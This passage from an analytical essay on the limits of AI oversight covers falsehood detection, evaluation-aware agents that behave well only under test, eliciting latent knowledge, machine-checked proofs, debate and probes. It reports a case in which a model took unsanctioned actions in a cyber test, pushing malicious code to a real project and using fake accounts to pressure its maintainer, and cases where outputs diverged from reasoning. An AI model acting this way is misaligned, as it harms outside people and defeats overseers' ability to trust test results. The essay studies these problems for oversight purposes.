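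Much smaller traces can be enough if they are well designed. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) attach a colour to each prefix of an example string. They prove that for an alphabet of *k* symbols, *k* + 1 colours can make any countable list of languages identifiable. For infinite regular languages, two colours are enough.

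In the warranty example, if we write month *n* as *n* strokes, the alphabet has one symbol, so by the theorem, two colours are enough. Let green mean that cover continues after a given month and red mean that it ends there. A paid repair in the last month of a limited warranty is then marked red. The overseer can guess "lifetime" until a red mark appears, and then knows exactly how long the warranty lasts, even though the file still contains only repairs that the manufacturer paid for.

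The annotator has to know the truth and report it correctly. Charikar and colleagues show that a larger set of colours can tolerate a limited amount of corruption. Comments and reasoning steps in real training data play a similar role to the colours, but nobody has designed them to meet this condition. If the AI system under oversight writes its own trace, it may adapt the trace to what the overseer looks for.

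### How far the theorems reach

The negative theorem depends on the list of candidates, much as earlier results depended on background assumptions. Every finite list satisfies Angluin's condition, so an overseer who knows that no warranty lasts more than 120 months, or that it lasts either 24 months or a lifetime, can build a detector that works in the limit, though with no deadline for when it becomes reliable. Under the second assumption, the detector flags the agent until a paid repair in month 25 or later appears, and a lifetime warranty may go a long time without one. Karbasi and colleagues say that detection from true examples alone is "typically impossible", but how often overseers face lists that fail Angluin's condition depends on what they already know about the subject.

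Karbasi and colleagues also make simplifying assumptions that mostly help the detector: every statement is clearly true or false, the examples contain no errors, there are no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing power. They reason that detection in real applications must be harder still, which is right for a detector that must eventually be correct about every possible model. A detector used in practice has an easier task because it deals with particular models and its users can tolerate some errors, and the theorem doesn't rule out one that catches 99% of falsehoods.

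For the same reason, poor results from practical detectors are weak evidence that the theorem explains their failures. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested six sets of detection metrics on four datasets and 37 language models and found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgments. Evaluation by language models, particularly GPT-4, worked best overall. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would detect false outputs. The disagreement with human judgments still shows why an overseer should check a detector against human labels before relying on it.

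Karbasi and colleagues take their labelling theorem as support for training models on human feedback. The theorem explains why false examples can provide information that no number of true ones can. But it assumes that every statement is labelled correctly, whereas people who rate a model's answers label only some statements and make mistakes. The researchers leave open how to handle noisy labels and how many negative examples a detector needs.

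Real models also keep making mistakes, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generators eventually stop. Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many errors and limit only their long-run rate. They show that for some uncountable collections of languages, every generator makes infinitely many errors, but some generator's error rate still falls to zero. A model's error rate may therefore tend to zero even though its errors never stop, so an overseer has to assess these as separate claims.

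Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking a detector only whether the density of falsehoods exceeds some threshold. This is no easier to answer in the limit, because an overseer who assumes nothing cannot settle a question about long-run frequency, even with every label available. It is much easier to answer for a fixed body of output. If an overseer picks 300 of last month's answers at random, has experts label them and finds no falsehoods, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of false answers that month. Random selection provides the independence the rule needs, but the bound does not apply to next month.

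The overseer also has to decide whether to count answers or distinct statements. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that a generator can lower its error rate by repeating correct strings more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the agent gives the same true answer 99 times out of 100 and invents a new falsehood the hundredth time. After 10,000 answers, its error rate is 1%, but it has made 100 different false statements and only one true one. A random sample of answers would measure the risk to a typical customer, but the overseer would have to sample distinct statements to see how little the agent can be trusted on a new question.

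## When the system under oversight shapes the evidence

A random sample of the refund agent's work lets the overseer bound its errors only if the agent behaves the same way in the sample as elsewhere. Suppose the shop tests the agent on invented customers before letting it deal with real ones. The agent may have learned to refuse doubtful refunds in general, or only when the customer looks invented. Either way, the test log will show no errors, however long the tests go on.

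Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* the choice between two hypotheses when it fits both. If two hypotheses predict the same results in every test, no method that uses only those results can show which is true, even in the limit, so more tests of the same kind don't help.

### Agreeing about the tests but not about the agent

Bayesian overseers face the same limit. Suppose E and F consider three hypotheses: the agent is careful everywhere, careful only in tests, or careless everywhere, mishandling half of all runs at random.

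| Hypothesis | E's prior | E after 20 clean tests | F's prior | F after 20 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful everywhere | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Careful only in tests | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Careless everywhere | 0.3 | Below 0.000001 | 0.4 | Below 0.000001 |

A careless agent has less than one chance in a million of getting through 20 tests cleanly, so both overseers all but rule it out. Clean tests were certain under the other two hypotheses, so neither these tests nor any further ones will change the odds between them. Those odds stay at each overseer's prior, six to one for E and one to two for F.

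E and F now agree almost perfectly about what future tests will show, as the merging theorem implies for overseers who satisfy absolute continuity. But the theorem covers only claims whose truth the complete log would determine, and a log of tests doesn't determine how the agent treats real customers. On that question, their disagreement has grown. Their probabilities that the agent is careful only in tests differed by 0.3 before the tests and now differ by more than 0.5, and both probabilities have risen.

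### The indistinguishability theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem formally. A test is a finite protocol, so it can produce only a finite set of interaction records. A hypothesis about the agent specifies how it would behave in every possible interaction, tested or not. The agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a cue that carries information about whether it is being tested. In the shop, the cue could be the age of a customer's account, if all the invented customers have accounts less than a day old.

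An agent can meet this definition without any concept of a test. In one of Santos-Grueiro's toy examples, an agent has to cross a field of lava by a bridge. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. An agent that has learned to follow guardrails passes every test and then walks into the lava when they are missing. A cleverer agent might recognise the tests and behave well to pass them. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes such strategic behaviour from fragility, but the theorem applies to both because they look the same in the tests.

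For a given test, the *indistinguishability set* of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities to all possible results. Passing the test can show that the true hypothesis about the agent is in such a set, but not which member it is.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include agents that respond to cues about testing.
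- Two of the hypotheses agree throughout the tested interactions and differ elsewhere.

Therefore, no test limited to those interactions can do better than guessing which hypothesis is true. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the agent's responses, averaged over the cues that can occur during tests. The tester's inputs have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by assumption so do the agent's responses, which makes every record equally probable under both. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates the effect in a small language model, which shows that such agents can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

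### What awareness adds to finite testing

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Once two hypotheses agree on everything the tester will see, the conclusion follows immediately. The assumption that agents can respond to cues is unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that finite testing is enough to leave rival hypotheses, but elsewhere attributes the result to awareness.

Suppose an agent ignores all cues about testing but mishandles every refund above $5,000. Tests that stop at $5,000 will miss the fault, but it will appear if the overseer keeps adding larger refunds and eventually tests every amount. The claim that the agent handles every amount properly is then refutable. Finite testing therefore leaves the overseer uncertain at any given time, but it doesn't prevent success in the limit. If the overseer instead draws the tests at random from real requests, 300 clean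 runs support a 1% bound on the failure rate without covering every amount.

An agent that can tell tests from real use can defeat both remedies. If it misbehaves only when an account is more than a day old, it will pass tests at every amount, and it will pass on copies of real requests if they come from new accounts. An overseer who discovers this can create some older accounts, so the fault becomes an ordinary gap in coverage. The agent can therefore defeat a persistent tester only through cues that the tester doesn't know about or can't reproduce. This problem is narrower than the theorem suggests, but more tests of the same kind won't solve it.

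Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound on how much cues can make an agent's behavior differ between tests and real use. Let *I* be the information, in bits, that everything the agent observes carries about which setting it is in, with the two equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2*I*). If the available cues let the agent guess the setting correctly 54% of the time, and are equally reliable in both settings, *I* is about 0.0046 and the bound is just under 10 percentage points.

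Making tests harder to recognise therefore makes them more informative. But in this example, an agent with a perfect test record could still misbehave on nearly 10% of real runs. To get the bound down to one percentage point, the overseer would have to keep the agent from guessing correctly more than about 50.4% of the time. It is also hard to be sure of *I*, because even if a program trained to tell tests from real use fails, a more capable model may find a cue that the program missed.

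### Newer models that attack less

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

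In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the difference to better alignment. A news report, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about which explanation is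 right. The two organisations had shared transcripts and findings, so they may be in much the same position as E and F.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently if it believed it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 described the real maintainer it was attacking as simulated.

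Some cues may be impossible to simulate. During one simulated run, Anthropic's Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was cryptographically valid. A simulator can write text that looks like a certificate, but it can't forge a valid one for a site whose keys it lacks, so a model that could reliably run this check would have a cue the simulator couldn't copy. But in another run, Mythos 5 concluded from fabricated certificate details that it had reached the real GitHub, a code-sharing site.

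### Two reporters with the same answers

Since behaviour in tests isn't enough, an overseer might look inside the model. But even complete access to a model's internal states can leave the crucial question unanswered, a problem that the Alignment Research Center posed as *eliciting latent knowledge*.

In the standard example, cameras film a diamond in a vault. A model, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show if the vault's machinery carries out a given plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would appear to show the diamond in place, but the predictor might represent the theft internally, because modeling what happens in the vault helps it forecast the video. The developers therefore train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer whether the diamond is still there.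 They train it on plans simple enough for people to judge the outcome, such as those that move only one piece of machinery.

Training could produce a translator, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, or an imitator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both get every training case right, because the people who supplied the labels judged those cases correctly. They differ only when the video would fool a person. In those cases, people either can't supply a label or supply a wrong one that rewards the imitator. The detection theorem for labelled statements does not solve this problem, because it requires someone to eventually label each falsehood correctly.

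The developers can read every number inside the predictor, but they can't tell which interpretation of the numbers is correct. Even if training finds the simpler program first, that program may not be the translator. The predictor may represent the vault in terms very unlike ours, and translating those terms could take more work than predicting what a person would believe.

### A precedent in the study of the mind

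Glymour argued that neuropsychology has a similar problem, because behaviour alone can't distinguish between some designs of the mind. Neuropsychologists try to work out which modules the mind contains and how they connect. For example, one module might analyse the sounds of speech and pass the result to another that recognises words. Their evidence comes from comparing the responses of healthy people with those of people who have brain damage.

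Glymour also examined how much it would help to have richer evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a *double dissociation*, in which one patient understands spoken words but not written ones, and another has the reverse problem. If the two abilities used exactly the same modules, damage that destroyed one would destroy the other too, so the pair of patients suggests that each ability depends on something the other doesn't need.

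Bub instead restricted the possible architectures. Each one is a graph that permits certain paths between modules, and an arrow from one module to another means that the first calls on the second. Under Bub's assumptions about the connections, an inquirer can find the graph of a normal mind by always choosing a graph that fits the record of behaviour, such that no other fitting graph permits only some of its paths. This is like guessing that a warranty ends with the last paid repair. The method works because the assumptions exclude architectures that would otherwise be indistinguishable, and it may settle on the wrong graph if the assumptions are false.

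### What could separate the hypotheses about an AI

Santos-Grueiro suggests a restriction that could serve the same purpose as Bub's assumptions. If an agent were too simple to represent its context, such as a policy with no memory, an overseer might be able to identify from tests how it behaves everywhere. This doesn't help with language models, which are useful largely because they respond to context.

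A more practical assumption is that the agent can't predict which of its real runs someone will check. The shop can arrange this by choosing runs at random after they have finished. The rule of three then applies to that month's real work. The checkers must still be able to recognise misbehaviour from the records, and they will find it only after it has happened.

Researchers can also get richer evidence by changing what a model sees. The transcript of the July attack fits two explanations. Mythos 5 may have attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, or it may have been intent on attacking and called the maintainer simulated to justify it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation from just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

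After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. If a mistaken belief about the maintainer had been driving the attack, the edits should have reduced it, so the experiment counts against that explanation. However, the model may have discounted the edits because the replays were simulations. The experiment also shows that a model's correct answer may be a poor guide to its actions.

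A model's written reasoning can reveal what its final output hides. In an earlier study, AISI looked at cases in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage it had already reasoned about. In 65% of them, the model's output to users didn't match its reasoning. But the reasoning also comes from the system under test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify it. They also say they couldn't have understood the incident without the reasoning.

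A model's failure to mention tests in this reasoning is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed them. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned alignment tests while working, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

Overseers could avoid relying on what a model writes by looking for evidence inside it. For example, researchers could switch off the part of the model that seems to represent being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. If it starts to misbehave, its good conduct may have depended on detecting the test, or switching off that part may have damaged something else. If nothing changes, the researchers may have switched off the wrong part, or another part may do the same job.

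Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour and not just to behaviour specific to tests. A detector trained only on test runs has this problem, because the internal state it has learned to recognise as "careful" might occur only in tests. Its developers can check it on models deliberately trained to behave well only under test. To rely on it for other models, they must assume that a model that picked up the same habit by accident would have similar internal states.

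## Whether help from AI can make a claim easier to settle

An overseer who lacks the evidence to settle a claim may be able to get it from the AI system that made the claim. Labels helped in this way in the warranty example, where one refused repair showed that a claim was false, which no number of paid repairs could show. An AI system can sometimes offer a proof, which is even better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

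In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released, a few hours apart, AI-written proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on an *n* × *n* table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half. It can be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

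An overseer could have tried to settle this case by case. For one table size and one limit on the number of operations, a computer could in principle decide whether any calculation within the limit works. But the conjecture is that *for every* power of *n* *there is* a table size at which the permanent needs more operations than that power allows. It has the same form as "Every request eventually receives an acknowledgement", so checking cases would at best have refuted it in the limit.

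The proofs replace this endless series of cases with a finite file. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote theirs in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, then accepts or rejects the file. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's proof at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this level of checking goes well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

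The checker needs none of the ingenuity that went into finding the proof. The same month, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

### What the check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false.

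That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the shop wants a proof that its refund code never pays an unapproved claim, and the formal definition of "unapproved" accidentally fits no claim at all. The statement is then true of any code, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. Xena looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

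An overseer can limit this problem by using a short statement built from definitions that experts have already examined. Anthropic reports that when Claude formalised the real Fermat theorem, over eleven days and 13 million lines, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where specialists had already vetted it. Volunteers then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's file proves exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

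Other statements need far more reading. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal version depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Claims about AI systems are likely to need a lot of reading too, because no library contains a vetted definition of "leaks a password" or "misleads a customer".

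The checker can also be wrong. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had seen no agent attempt this unless someone asked it to. The remedy is to run several checkers written by different people, and Breitner has built one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The kernel is the easier part of the problem because an overseer can always add another checker, whereas someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what the shop wants.

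### What no general procedure can decide

Proofs are powerful, but Alan Turing's result on halting rules out a program that takes any agent's code and determines whether the agent is safe.

Suppose some procedure could always determine whether a program eventually halts. Someone could then write a new program that reads another program's text and uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when given its own text. The new program runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When given its own text, the new program therefore halts exactly when the procedure answers that it doesn't. The procedure's answer is wrong in this case, so no procedure can always determine whether a program halts.

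The same goes for the claim "this agent never leaks a password". For any program, we can build an agent that runs it silently and leaks a password if and only if the program halts. Anyone who could decide whether any given agent leaks could therefore decide whether any given program halts. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

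Even so, "this program halts" remains verifiable and "this program never leaks a password" remains refutable, so an overseer can still settle either claim in the limit.

### Undecidable or merely expensive

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and with a tractable amount of computation. The argument combines two obstacles that call for different responses. Some of the questions have no general procedure for answering them, while others have one that may take too long to run.

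*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which presents alignment through machine learning as a logical contradiction, has a result of the second kind. Yao states that verifying a policy's safety is *coNP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if they are hard to find. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of finding the prime factors of a large number. For a coNP claim, a computer can quickly check a *counterexample* instead. NP and coNP claims are therefore finite versions of verifiable and refutable claims, respectively, with "quickly" in place of "eventually".

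| Question | Status | What the overseer is up against |
|---|---|---|
| Is an arbitrary program safe on every possible input? | Undecidable | No procedure is right about every program |
| Does a safety condition hold in every finite configuration, of whatever size? | Undecidable, but refutable | A search finds any counterexample, but may never end if there is none |
| Is one fixed, finite system safe? | Decidable, but PSPACE-hard in the worst case | The check may take longer than anyone can wait |
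| Does a policy avoid harm on every input, in Yao's setting? | coNP-complete | A counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find |
| Does this file prove this formal statement? | Decidable, and practical even for very long proofs | Someone must confirm that the statement is the right one |

PSPACE, in the third row, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an unreasonable amount of time. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the difficulty with chess. Because chess has finitely many positions, every question about who can force a win has a correct answer, but there are far too many positions to search.

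The undecidability results are proved unconditionally. The results about computational difficulty describe the worst case and rest on conjectures, since nobody has proved that PSPACE problems, or even NP problems, lack fast solutions. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't change this because, as Fortnow points out, calculations restricted to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computation.

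### A proof about one program

Turing's and Rice's theorems don't prevent an overseer from proving that a particular agent is safe. For example, a program that prints "clean" forever and does nothing else never leaks a password, and a proof of this takes a few lines. The theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for *every* program, but not one that is never wrong and sometimes answers "don't know".

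The overseer can therefore refuse to deploy any agent that comes without a proof. This replaces the refutable claim "the agent will never leak a password" with the verifiable claim "there is a proof that it never will". Checking a supplied proof is decidable, so an AI system that writes the agent and its proof together puts its claim in the easiest class, provided the formal statement is right.

Some safe agents can't be proved safe. If a reliable proof system could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does, an overseer could run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so every reliable proof system must leave some true claims that a program runs forever unproved. An overseer who insists on proofs will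 therefore reject some safe agents, but the theorems don't show that the useful ones must be among those rejected.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can have a certificate of safety, but holds that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a *lasting* one. This doesn't follow. Suppose an agent rewrites itself every night to add a new greeting, and every version sends its refunds through the same unaltered code, which caps them at $100. The agent never stops changing, yet one proof of the cap covers every version. The theorem behind the argument shows only that no algorithm can predict the effect of self-modification for every program the modification could apply to.

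A similar gap weakens the paper's case against having one AI system supervise another. The paper argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violation, while one that is strong enough needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a problem for a supervisor that only watches behaviour, because it sees finitely many cases. A proof checker instead examines the code and an argument about the code. The Lean kernel is much weaker than the models that write proofs for it, but it still catches their invalid steps.

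For today's language models, the more serious obstacle is finding something to prove. The refund code has a clear specification, but it is hard to see what formal statement would capture "this model doesn't make things up", or what a proof of it would look like for a network with billions of parameters. A proof about the code also wouldn't rule out an employee reading passwords aloud. Proof will help most where the shop can give the critical step to a small program and leave the rest to the model.

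### Debate

When an overseer has no proof to check, a second AI system may be able to point out where an argument fails. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. If debate works as hoped, the judge will have to check only a small part of the argument.

Suppose the refund agent claims that last month's 1,024 refunds came to $51,300, and the overseer has time to look at one receipt. If an opponent disputes the total, the agent must give a total for each half of the list, and the overseer checks that the two add up to $51,300. The opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong, the agent splits that half again, and after ten rounds a single refund remains. The overseer then checks the amount the agent gave for that refund against the receipt.

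If the original total was wrong, then at every split either the parts don't add up or at least one of them is also wrong, so an opponent who knows the receipts can always trace the error to a single line. If the total was right, the agent can give true totals at every split, and the opponent has no error to find. Checking ten additions and one receipt therefore replaces a full audit.

Debate also works for claims about chains of moves and replies, such as the claim that White can force checkmate within 40 moves from a given position. The search is enormous, but if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to follow one game. Irving and his colleagues showed that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE, a class that includes the computationally demanding problem of checking one fixed, finite system. Debate is therefore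 aimed at claims that are decidable but require more computation than an overseer can do alone.

The debaters still have to find the winning moves. If White has a forced win but the debater playing White is too weak to see it, the judge will reach the wrong verdict. Debate also depends on the two systems really trying to beat each other and on the judge being right about the last step. If the opponent has the same blind spots as the agent, perhaps because it is a copy of the same model, it may not object to an error they both make. If the dispute comes down to whether a refund was *fair*, the last step may be as hard to judge as the original question.

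Debate does little to settle open-ended claims about the future. If the agent claims that there will never be an incident, the opponent will naturally respond by naming a run that will go wrong. If it names run 900,000, the overseer must wait until then to check. The debaters could instead argue about the agent's code, which would let the opponent name an input that the overseer can try immediately. A successful challenge refutes the claim, but if the challenge fails, the overseer learns only that this opponent found nothing, and how strong that evidence is depends on how good the opponent is at searching.

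### Drawing out answers without labels

The overseer could also try to read the answer from inside the model. As with the reporter in the diamond example, finding the right internal signal is difficult when nobody can label the hard cases. One of the two main approaches is to train on easy questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The other, *unsupervised elicitation*, uses no labels and relies on properties that true answers should have.

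One such property is consistency. A well-known method gives a model the same claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records its internal activity each time. It then looks for a direction in that activity along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Truth would produce this pattern, since a claim and its denial can't both be true, but so would "what a typical customer believes" or "what a liberal would say".

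Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published by Anthropic, tested how much this matters. They compared prompting methods with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and included random baselines and versions trained with the correct labels as a ceiling. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are old and small by now. Each test made the task less tidy in a way that real oversight is likely to be:

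- **A misleading feature stands out.** The researchers added sycophancy, punctuation or changes of tense to worked solutions of school mathematics problems, with no connection to whether the solutions were correct. They also used political statements that differ in both truth and political leaning.
- **Failures are rare.** Methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.
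- **Some questions have no factual answer.** The researchers mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgments, on which a good method should give intermediate scores.

No method did reliably well on all three. Performance fell as the added features became more prominent, and on the political statements most methods tracked political leaning even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. On the command sequences, the unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced training data, partly because they responded to features such as length. They often did worse when malicious examples were scarce. Many methods were at least as confident about value judgments as about arithmetic. One method, which repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

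Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies, and both sometimes helped. One pooled the scores of several probes, and the other combined easy labelled examples with unlabelled hard ones. Pooling stopped the political leaning in the factual statements from distracting one type of probe, but it failed on a similar test with online comments, where the distraction was toxicity.

Some of these datasets are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and newer models might do better. But their warning about silent failure doesn't depend on which models are used. Overseers need these methods most when they have no correct answers to check against, and then they can't tell whether a method has picked up the wrong signal. The tests also didn't include a model that deliberately interferes with the reading. For now, an answer obtained this way is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a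 final answer.

### The precedent of science

Some alignment researchers are encouraged by the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew beforehand and that no authority could have certified. These researchers argue that if a community of fallible people can do this, we should find out how and train AI systems in the same way.

Part of the explanation is that scientists can correct their mistakes using feedback from the world, such as the result of an experiment or whether a bridge stands. This is a precedent for reliability in the limit, but it sets no limit on how long correction takes. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s. The record also favours the successes, because we can't list the truths that science has failed to reach.

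In peer review, which resembles debate or training a model to please a grader, researchers have learned to produce results that reviewers like, and many of those results have failed to replicate. A group of AI graders with no outside check could likewise converge on a consistent but false account, as a probe can. Testing a small share of the claims by experiment might be enough to prevent this, but that is still a conjecture.

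Much scientific progress also comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and report honestly what they find. This is the hardest part of science to apply to overseeing AI, because overseers don't already know that an AI system is honest and competent. If they did, they could ask it whether it had stopped making things up. Unlike nature, an AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested.

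Betting markets suggest a more practical approach. A forecaster can profit from a good idea long before an experiment confirms it, by persuading others to change their bets. Developers could similarly reward a model for arguments that improve forecasts of later results. The model would be rewarded sooner, but the bets must eventually pay out. A market on whether the refund agent will have an incident this year can pay either side, whereas a market on whether it will *ever* have one can pay only those who bet that it will.

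## Long-horizon oversight: delayed outcomes and decisions that cannot be undone

A market on whether the refund agent will have an incident this year pays out in December, but many important claims about AI work take much longer to resolve. Suppose the shop's owner asks an AI agent to plan and run a new warehouse, and the agent predicts that the warehouse will pay for itself within five years. This claim is decidable because, by the end of year five, the accounts will show whether it is true, but if it is false, they may not show that any sooner.

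A claim's logical class determines whether an answer must eventually come, but not how long it takes. "The agent will never leak a password" is only refutable, yet a leak could refute it the same day. Knowing that the agent's claim is decidable is of little help to an overseer who has to decide in year one whether to expand the warehouse.

The owner could set milestones, such as signing up 50 suppliers by month six. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that medical researchers require an early measure to predict the final outcome in the population of interest before it can support a claim about that outcome. No one can tell whether early supplier numbers predict a profitable warehouse until someone has followed enough warehouses to the end.

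Evaluators measure AI systems on much shorter work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If that pace continues, horizons will pass a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. Systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*), but this would shift the date by only about four months.

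A long time horizon need not mean a long wait, because an agent may finish 27 hours of human work much faster than a person. But an agent cannot shorten the wait for results that depend on five years of customers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that training is also harder in such cases, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is difficult to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Overseers may therefore have the least evidence about the kinds of work that models have practiced least.

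### Slow trials that fail together

Suppose each project takes a year, and the overseer wants to show that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of them. By the rule of three, the overseer needs about 300 finished projects without a failure, which would take about 300 years if the agent ran them one after another.

Running all 300 projects at once would take one year, but they would share that year's conditions. Suppose a supply crisis occurs in one year out of ten and ruins every project under way. The long-run failure rate is 10%, but in nine years out of ten the overseer sees 300 successes and wrongly reports a rate below 1%. The 300 projects count as a single trial as evidence about crises. The overseer would need 29 calm years in a row to show with 95% confidence that crises occur in fewer than one year in ten.

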